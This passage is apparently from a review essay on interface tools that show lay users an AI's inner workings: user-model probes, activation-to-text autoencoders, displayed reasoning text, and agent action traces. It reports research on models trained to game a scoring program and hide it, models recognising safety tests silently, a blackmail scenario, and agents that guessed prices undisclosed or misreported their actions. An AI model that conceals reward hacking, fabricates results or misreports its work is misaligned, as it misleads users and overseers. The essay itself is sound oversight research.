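| Control probes: accuracy on unseen synthetic conversations | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes: successful shifts | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: successful shifts | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The shifts could have serious effects. When someone asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot originally suggested direct and connecting flights. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

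Before using a reading probe, the system adds the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to the end of the conversation. The probe might therefore detect an inference that the network makes only because of those words, which would make the display misleading. But the control probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message, were nearly as accurate, so the information seems to be present without the added words.

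The dashboard, TalkTuner, sits beside an ordinary chat window. It shows the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage, and updates both during the conversation. Every attribute starts as "unknown". The user can click an arrow to set an attribute, for example "male" to 100%, and the chatbot then writes its answer again. The percentages are the probes' confidence, which a user could easily mistake for the chatbot's.

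Nineteen people, 11 women and 8 men, tried the dashboard. Sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and all had used chatbots before. Each asked for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window for one task, a window with the display for another, and one with both the display and the controls for the third. They thought aloud while they worked, filled in questionnaires and gave a short interview at the end.

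The probes were much less accurate with these people than with the synthetic users. After six turns of conversation, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so the display's accuracy on that attribute with real people is unknown.

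However, the dashboard can accurately show the chatbot's model of the user even when that model is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot's activations indicated a female user. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the dashboard matched the chatbot's behaviour but not the user. For someone trying to understand an agent, this kind of accuracy matters more. The 78% figure does not measure it, because it compares the dashboard with the participants rather than with what the network was doing.

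Some participants had not known that a chatbot might adapt its answers to assumptions about them. Nearly half found what they considered biased responses, mostly by changing an attribute and comparing answers. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status towards "low". Another noticed that answers became much shorter when the education or status setting changed. Three found that answers were more detailed when the chatbot treated them as men than as women. The controls let lay users run small experiments, which the display alone did not. But a single pair of answers is weak evidence, since a chatbot's replies can vary for other reasons, and setting an attribute to 100% may push the network further than an ordinary conversation would.

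The dashboard made people trust the chatbot more in some cases and less in others. Ten participants said they trusted it more when the dashboard was right about them. Finding stereotyped answers often lowered their trust. One woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said that the chatbot seemed to have "an extra filter over it" that might keep information from her.

Chen and colleagues describe users as calibrating their trust, but only some of these changes are calibration in the sense of relying on a system within its limits. Users who discover that answers depend on gender have good reason to be wary of them, but a chatbot that has a user's age right may still be wrong about flights. The study did not test whether participants accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones, or whether they could predict the effect of changing an attribute. The evidence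 of what they learned comes from their own comments, and the group was small and highly educated.

The display also encouraged some people to see the chatbot as human-like. Six participants said that the chatbot's internal picture of the user partly resembled how people deal with each other, and one found it "very reassuring" that chatbots mimic this. Five said they were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants rated their desire to see the display 6.11 out of 7 on average.

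### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers built it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that translates activations into several short paragraphs of English. These paragraphs can mention things that nobody thought to ask about.

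A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer of the network at one token (a word or part of a word) and writes a description of them. The reconstructor receives only the description and predicts the original activations from it. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original. The idea is that if the reconstructor succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activations.

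The researchers score the reconstruction by comparing its average squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

Score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of guessing the average)

The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

A description can get a high score without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary text. The finished descriptions still have the style of those summaries, with short paragraphs under topic headings. Because this orderly format comes from the initial training, it isn't evidence of how orderly the network's internal processing is.

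### How researchers check the translations

The two models might develop a private code in which words mean something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, which suggests that most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

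They also tested whether the content of a translation is related to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the translation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the network had already represented the rhyme. The researchers edited the translation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the network's activations at that point. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

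Translations can also contain information that the model does not give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language of essay writers from nine language backgrounds. It answered once from the essay and once from translations of its own activations from reading the essay. They ran the same test for the age of bloggers and the period of old books. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the translations for almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the original text alone, so this advantage may be limited to facts that a model represents but cannot put into words.

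For someone who relies on an agent, the most practical check is whether translations of its activations expose invented results. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were missing information it needed, and kept the cases in which it made up an answer without admitting it. Some translations contained phrases such as "mock license records". In honest transcripts, their scoring method raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. But the results varied too much between training runs for them to compare versions of the tool with this test.

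### False details and missing causes

Translations often contain false statements. Errors about the text the model has just read are the clearest, because anyone can check them. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The translation correctly described a university event to promote Korean, but wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more generally that claims about themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. They advise reading translations for themes that come up repeatedly.

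The training method helps explain why false details survive. Removing a false but related claim from a translation hurt the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. Mentioning the wrong university, for example, can raise the score because it still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about universities.

It is unclear whether longer training makes this problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the translations became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two papers studied different models and measured false claims differently. Chen proposes a training method that accounts for the full range of activations that could fit a description, and reports that it limits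 the growth of false details without losing the added usefulness.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims directly throughout training, the translations became vaguer. The Korean event became an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is harder to fault but less informative. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase improved accuracy with little extra vagueness. Results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some later got worse even as the reconstruction score continued to rise.

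Translations have done poorly at showing what caused a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and had a judge use the translation to decide whether the mark had caused the model's error. They then compared the judge's verdicts with what happened when they removed the mark. None of their improvements to the tool helped much with this task. They also cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that several tools for reading activations, including these translators, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. The evidence for translations is therefore weakest when readers use them to explain why a model gave an answer.

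### What Anthropic uses the tools for

The most successful uses treat a translation as a lead to follow up. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Once, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the translations had referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

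The tools can also help reveal what training has taught a model to favour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do things it had learned a scoring program would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Agents with access to translations could find the underlying cause of the model's quirks without seeing the training data. The translations mainly helped the agents connect the quirks to a single explanation, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

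Anthropic also uses translations to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any of the translations referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 actual evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The researchers stress that these rates are useful only for comparisons, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model treats the situation as a test 20% of the time.

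Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, instead of on a complete account of how networks function. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only their written text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. The team has also put significant effort into investigating unwanted behaviour by AI systems, such as cyber exploits against real targets and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often require knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances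 drove its decision. The tests with edited prompts suggest that translations alone would be weak evidence about those circumstances.

### What a fluent translation may lead a reader to assume

The verbalizer, a separate model, composes each translation from the list of numbers that makes up a model's activations, but a lay user would naturally read the translation as a transcript of the model's thoughts. In a test where a model had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one translation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The activations may well have contained information associated with staged scenarios, and other experiments support this. The phrase's first-person voice, feeling and suspicion of manipulation are much harder to verify.

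Words for mental states can also suggest the wrong motive. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some of the translations referred to deception, and someone who read only those might conclude that the model had planned to deceive the user. Because these references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, the researchers concluded that the network had detected the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method of tracing influences within the network indicated that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and gave that answer more weight than the tool's.

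Each translation covers only one layer at one token, though several well-written paragraphs can also make it seem complete. In the blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, yet translations taken right beside those words did not mention that possibility. In the investigation of Claude Haiku 3.5, translations from a later layer never mentioned the scoring program, while those from an earlier layer did. A topic's absence from a translation is therefore poor evidence that the network has not represented it.

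People who watched R5 filled gaps in the display with their own stories, such as that the robot was making a map. A translator can supply a false story itself, with names and quotations that make it more convincing. This risk may be lower with less fluent tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out individual concepts from a network's middle layers. Someone who sees only "rabbit" and "carrot" has to work out the connection themselves, so they may be more aware that they are guessing.

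The existing tests don't show how lay users would respond to either format, because language models did most of the reading and scoring. An experiment with people could give one group translations of an agent's activations, a second group translations from a different conversation on a similar topic, and a third group only the transcript. Each group would predict how the agent would respond to an edited prompt and rate how well they understood the agent. If the first two groups gave equally high ratings but only the first predicted well, the translations would be informative but readers wouldn't know when to believe them. If neither predicted better than the third group, any feeling of insight would have come from the translations' prose.

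## Reasoning text shown to users

Most lay users see reasoning text, which a language model writes step by step before its answer. Translating a model's activations takes a second model and access to the inside of the first, but reasoning text is already in ordinary language, with remarks such as "Wait, is that right?" It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many people read it that way.

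### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, running its network on all the text so far, including its own earlier output, to choose each new token. Writing down an intermediate result therefore makes it available later. If a model writes that 20% of 20 students is 4, it can later subtract 4 from 20 without working out the percentage again. Developers first got models to write out intermediate steps by asking them to think step by step. They now train "reasoning models" to do this by default, often by rewarding correct final answers.

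*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning tokens, which carry information from one round of the model's computation to the next, from the reasoning text, which is the same sequence as a person understands it in English. A filler phrase may affect the rest of the computation more than the sentence a reader sees as the turning point. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to make the text's meaning in English match the tokens' role in the computation.

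### Why many products show a summary

Raw reasoning text is long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averages over 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided such texts into steps and counted about 456 per competition maths problem for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the raw text, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

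People do find summaries easier. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had 100 people read answers to five questions about which events overlapped in time. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of text, and rated it on five-point scales:

| | Could follow each step | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.46 | 4.65 |
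| Summary of that text | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps assembled by an algorithm | 4.84 | 2.31 |

These ratings measure how well people felt they followed the text. The questionnaire's "faithfulness" items covered only whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the given facts, so a coherent explanation unrelated to the model's computation could have received the highest score.

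Companies may also have a commercial reason to hide the raw text, because rivals could use it to train their own models. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each kind of text, and three of the four were most accurate when trained on the raw version.

However, a summary can lose useful information, such as a warning that the model is unsure of a step. Lee and colleagues checked the steps that reasoning models had commented on while solving maths and science problems. Steps followed by a positive remark were correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for an uncertain remark and 46% for a negative one.

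ReTrace uses another model to sort the reasoning text into phases, displays them as a timeline or as nested boxes, and lets the reader open any phase to see the original wording. In a study with 18 people, participants described the reasoning more accurately and with less effort when they used either display than when they read the raw text. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text matches what happened in the network, so a reader could understand the text perfectly and still have a false mental model of the system that wrote it.

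### How much the written steps matter

One way to test whether reasoning text is faithful is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often individual steps were necessary for the answer. For most of the general-purpose models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, steps were necessary less than 18% of the time, a pattern the paper calls decorative reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on school maths problems, the figure was 54%.

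Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, got much higher figures with a test inside the network. They gave small Qwen models chains of invented facts in which each step named the next thing to look up. They then changed one fact, ran the model again, and copied the activations from the altered step into the original run. If the model used that step, its final answer should switch to the one implied by the altered fact. With Qwen3-4B this happened 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they put the activations in a random place. Editing the written step switched the answer in 88% of cases, so editing text somewhat overstated how much the model relied on the step.

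These puzzles make faithful text more likely, because the model needs each result to find the next. Even so, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B used only 55% of its written steps in this sense, and the rate fell from 68% for two-step chains to 30% for six-step ones. The faithfulness of reasoning text depends on the model and the problem, and readers usually can't tell whether the text in front of them is faithful.

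### Deleting one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences influenced a later one. They treat each sentence as a step. To find out whether a target step *t* depends on an earlier step *c*, they delete *c*, keep every other step before *t*, and have the model write the next sentence again:

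c → t if and only if M(q, S without c) ≉ M(q, S)

Here *q* is the question, S is all the steps before *t*, and M is the next sentence the model writes. The symbol ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. The step just before the target is exempt, because the model would write it again.

One question in the test concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model has to work out his weekly distance. Before the target step, it wrote six sentences, four of which were options for the participants:

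1. **A:** a remark that James is doing sprints
2. **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
3. a statement that it needs the weekly total
4. **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
5. **D:** a remark that it should start by getting clear about the parts of the problem
6. a statement that he does three sprints per session, three times a week

The target step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is C, though B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that mentions the distance. When C was deleted, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no real difference, presumably because the question also gives the distance.

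The researchers built 50 such questions from the reasoning texts of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school maths problems. Another language model judged whether each regenerated sentence had changed in meaning, and the researchers discarded borderline cases. Both reasoning models always chose their most probable token, so no change in meaning could come from random sampling. Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions. They could see how the target step would begin if the crucial step were missing, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

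Participants got 29% right on average; guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Neither taking longer nor having a technical background helped. People scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 21% on Qwen's. That is worse than guessing, and suggests that something about Qwen's texts drew people to the wrong sentences.

Participants were also often wrong when they agreed with each other. On 25 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was correct on 40% of those questions. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) In one text about a house that rises in value, the target step was "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." Most participants chose an earlier sentence that made the same point, but when the researchers deleted that sentence, the model produced the idea again. The correct answer was a restatement of the problem near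 the start.

### Whether deletion is a fair test of understanding

The test fairly checks one belief, that a reader can see which sentence led the model to write another. Levy and colleagues call this a necessary condition for the text to explain how the model reached its conclusion. That claim is too strong, because deleting a step misses some of the ways a model can use it and picks up influences that don't affect the answer.

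Deleting part of the reasoning text reveals its influence only if the model can't get the same information elsewhere. The model may well have taken the 60 metres from B when B was there, and from the question when B was deleted. A participant who chose B would then be marked wrong despite correctly identifying the source of the number.

The house example also shows that reasoning models often regenerate an idea after someone removes it, a related problem that *Thought Branches* (2025) examines in detail. That paper therefore measures an idea's importance only in runs where the idea never comes back. *Thought Anchors* (2025) has the model rewrite everything from the chosen sentence onwards many times, and compares the final answers in runs where that sentence came out with a different meaning. Both methods can show whether a step affects the answer, whereas the test that participants took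 covers only the next sentence. Without C, the model would very probably still have concluded that James runs 540 metres, so someone who dismissed C as filler would have been right that the answer didn't depend on it.

Some of the dependencies may also be nearly accidental. When two continuations are almost equally probable, removing nearly any sentence could change which one the model produces, and a yes-or-no test does not distinguish this from a strong influence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), which also uses removal, treats importance as a matter of degree and compares only the most and least important steps.

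The researchers made no comparison with human writing. People might do just as badly if asked which sentence in a student's worked solution, once deleted, would have changed the student's next sentence. Without that baseline, the 29% score only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that models use language in a fundamentally different way from people.

Still, the gap between how the text reads and how the model uses it appears with another method. Lee and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark which steps followed from, checked or contradicted which others, and the annotators agreed closely. The researchers then blocked the network's access to one step at a time and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in later steps. These effects predicted the links the annotators marked hardly better than guessing that each step depends on the nearest ones. Some of this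 mismatch may be measurement noise, but it doesn't come from deleting sentences.

A better test of understanding would be to change a fact in the reasoning text and have people predict the final answer. The lookup puzzles would suit this test well because each altered step has a known consequence. Readers might do much better than 29% on it, at least if the model uses most of the steps it writes.

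### False trust

Many users care less about the model's process than about whether its answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning text helps with this when people cannot check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam in maths, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

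- **Solution only:** the answer with no explanation.
- **Reasoning text:** the raw text that R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of that text by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer is correct, written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek V3.
- **Two-sided explanation:** reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong, also by DeepSeek V3.

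They define false trust as the share of approved answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

By this measure, Viewer A in the earlier example of ten runs has a false trust of 30%, because three of the ten approved runs were wrong. Viewer B's is 14%, or one in seven. The measure differs from the rate at which people accept wrong answers, which the study also reports. Setting the two acceptance rates side by side shows how well each group told right from wrong:

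| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In the paper's figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the solution. People who saw the reasoning text accepted many more correct answers than that group and no more wrong ones, so the text seems to have helped them. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. These results contradict the paper's main claim that reasoning text and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and the statement in its introduction that they significantly increased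 false trust compared with no explanation.

In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute the solution-only result to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it implies the other groups got something useful from what they read. The paper's headline fits one-sided explanations better, since people who saw them accepted wrong answers slightly more often than the solution-only group did.

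Only two-sided explanations clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of correct ones, though summaries showed the same pattern more weakly. But each rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so a larger study could easily reorder the table. Even if every judgment were independent, the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The 15-point rise in correct answers accepted with reasoning text only just exceeds its margin, and the true margins are probably wider because the same people made repeated judgments.

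False trust, like accuracy in the ten-run example, depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% with only the solution and 7% with either reasoning text or two-sided explanations.

People's sense that an explanation had helped was a poor guide to whether they judged the AI's answer correctly. In 83% of cases, people said that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the reasoning text, although DeepSeek V3 had written the explanations without seeing how R1 got there. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they approved 87% of answers and were right 56% of the time. When they did not, they approved 36% and were right 67% of the time. Muddled reasoning text may have helped people notice that the model was struggling.

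A two-sided explanation is no more faithful than a one-sided one. In one example, R1 solves a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes a careless student might make, such as getting a sign wrong. Such a list can prompt people to be more careful, but they learn nothing from it about how the system works.

### When people know something the AI does not

An AI may be wrong because it lacks information that its user has. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told them the AI did not have this score.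 Participants made their own decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw brief or extensive reasoning, which the researchers had adapted from Gemini 2.5 Pro's output.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
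| Final decisions that matched the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, but those who saw reasoning adjusted less. When participants had the extra information, seeing reasoning led them to agree with the AI on about four more candidates in every 100. This effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning.

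The evidence that this harmed decisions is weaker. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that displayed reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge, because accuracy rose less between the two halves when it was shown. But they report that it modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was a good strategy. That higher starting point would shrink the gain even if everyone ended up equally accurate. The reasoning was also unusually one-sided, since even the extensive version gave three arguments for the same recommendation. Raw reasoning text with doubts and reversals might have been less persuasive.

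A "thinking" display can change how people see a chatbot even if it contains no reasoning about the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise et al., 2026), people described a personal problem, and some then saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, with a message that the chatbot either aimed to be supportive or would draw on expert knowledge. The chatbot followed the same instructions for generating advice in every case. People found it warmer and more empathetic after the supportive message, and more competent and trustworthy after the one about expertise. Those who saw no panel found the chatbot less engaging, and some took the panel's absence as a lack of effort or interest in them.

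### Finding mistakes in the text

Readers may be able to use reasoning text to spot errors, but the format they like best may not be the one that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning text in six formats, with errors planted in some of the texts. With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct texts. With a format that states a plan before carrying it out, which slightly more people preferred, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

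The results are suggestive at best. Each rate is based on roughly two dozen judgments, so the difference in false alarms amounts to about three people. The texts also averaged only four steps, and finding one bad step among four is very different from finding one among several hundred.

People often fail to notice when an AI's explanation leaves out a key step. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgment, with an explanation, about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in some of the explanations. Participants noticed only 39% of omissions, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. They also reported an error in 16% of explanations that had none. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors, but it did not increase the trust they reported.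 Users reading a model's reasoning text are probably even less likely to notice that it leaves out something that influenced the model, because they have nothing to compare it with, whereas these participants had the picture.

A mistake in the reasoning text does not necessarily mean the answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues traced the faulty steps in texts by three reasoning models and found that about 80% had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and only 14% led to a wrong one. A reader who rejects an answer at the first error will therefore reject many correct answers. To avoid this, they would have to trace the error through the rest of the text, which a short summary may not let them do.

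## Plans, action traces and reports from software agents

A software agent that books a shuttle or edits a program may take dozens of actions, whereas reasoning text leads up to a single answer. Some of those actions change things the user cares about. Most such agents display an action trace, a record of their steps, often with commentary and screenshots. Many also show a plan at the start and write a report at the end. These records are easier to check than reasoning text. Anyone can open a file to see whether an agent changed it, but to find out whether a written reasoning step mattered, researchers have to delete it and rerun the model.

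### One task through the records

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a team of agents. A language model called the Orchestrator plans and assigns the work, and other agents carry it out, including WebSurfer, which controls a browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used this system in three studies of how people check an agent's work. One task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times a year.

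The Orchestrator first writes a plan in plain English. For the aquarium, one step might send WebSurfer to find the prices and another might calculate the saving. The user can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and nothing runs until they accept it. The screen then shows a line of text for each action beside a live view of the browser. When a step is complete, its actions collapse under a summary. The software also takes screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon beside each action opens the matching one. At the end, the Orchestrator writes the final answer.

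| Record | Where it comes from | What it shows about the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The Orchestrator, plus any edits by the user | Where the agent intends to look for prices and what it will do with them |
| Action text and summaries | The language models in the team | The agent's own account of each step |
| Live view and screenshots | The browser | The pages and prices that were on the screen |
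| Final answer | The Orchestrator | The saving, with a short summary |

The software saves the whole conversation in a database, but the models' sentences can still be wrong. In the first study, one participant was ordering food and believed the action text, which reported that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant then found that the cart in the browser held two.

### Errors that people missed in the standard trace

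The first study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew about agents but had not used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once: the aquarium question, a pizza order, and a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. If the agent's estimate for one child is $10 too low, the saving over four visits will be off by $40, even if the arithmetic is right.

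The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents can get a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Some errors were omissions. In most of the wrong answers about tuna appetisers, the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A list of actions does not show which actions are missing, so a viewer has to know what to look for.

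Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer looked wrong. An estimated ticket price looks much like a real one, so it might not prompt them to check. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

These failure rates are weak evidence about agents in general, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and had people handle three at once. Later models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the study shows that users can miss an error that is on the screen.

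### Three shorter designs

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways of summarising a finished run:

- **Flowchart:** boxes for the main actions, with arrows to show their order.
- **Citation:** a short text that justifies the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, followed by a list of assumptions the agent had made.

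Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. For each design they saw two wrong answers and one correct one, and they could always open the full trace.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right verdicts on correct answers | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
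| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each design was tested on different tasks, so the errors in its tasks may have been easier to spot. Even if the tasks had been equally hard, a gap of six verdicts out of 23 could be due to chance. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design). They may have caught more errors because the specification, a checklist with little context, forced them to investigate.

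On average, participants ranked the full trace last when asked which display they preferred. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking put the full trace first because of its detail.

### How a reasonable process misleads

When people approved a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One person wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

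Looking at the process can reveal that a step is missing. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child. But it is a poor way to find a step that the agent carried out badly. To answer the aquarium question, an agent should find the prices, multiply the cost of the day tickets by four and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of this method looks the same whether the agent read the youth price on a website or made it up, because a summary tends to leave out where the price came from.

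Supporting evidence can also be falsely reassuring. Some participants approved wrong answers because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they had thought of, and several had not looked at every screenshot. In the third study, people often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

A list of assumptions can alert the user to a guessed price, but only if whoever compiles the list knows the price was a guess. In these studies the researchers compiled the lists by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the specification did too. The design could therefore highlight a guess that the agent had disclosed, but it would have repeated a false claim such as the one about three items in the cart.

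### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

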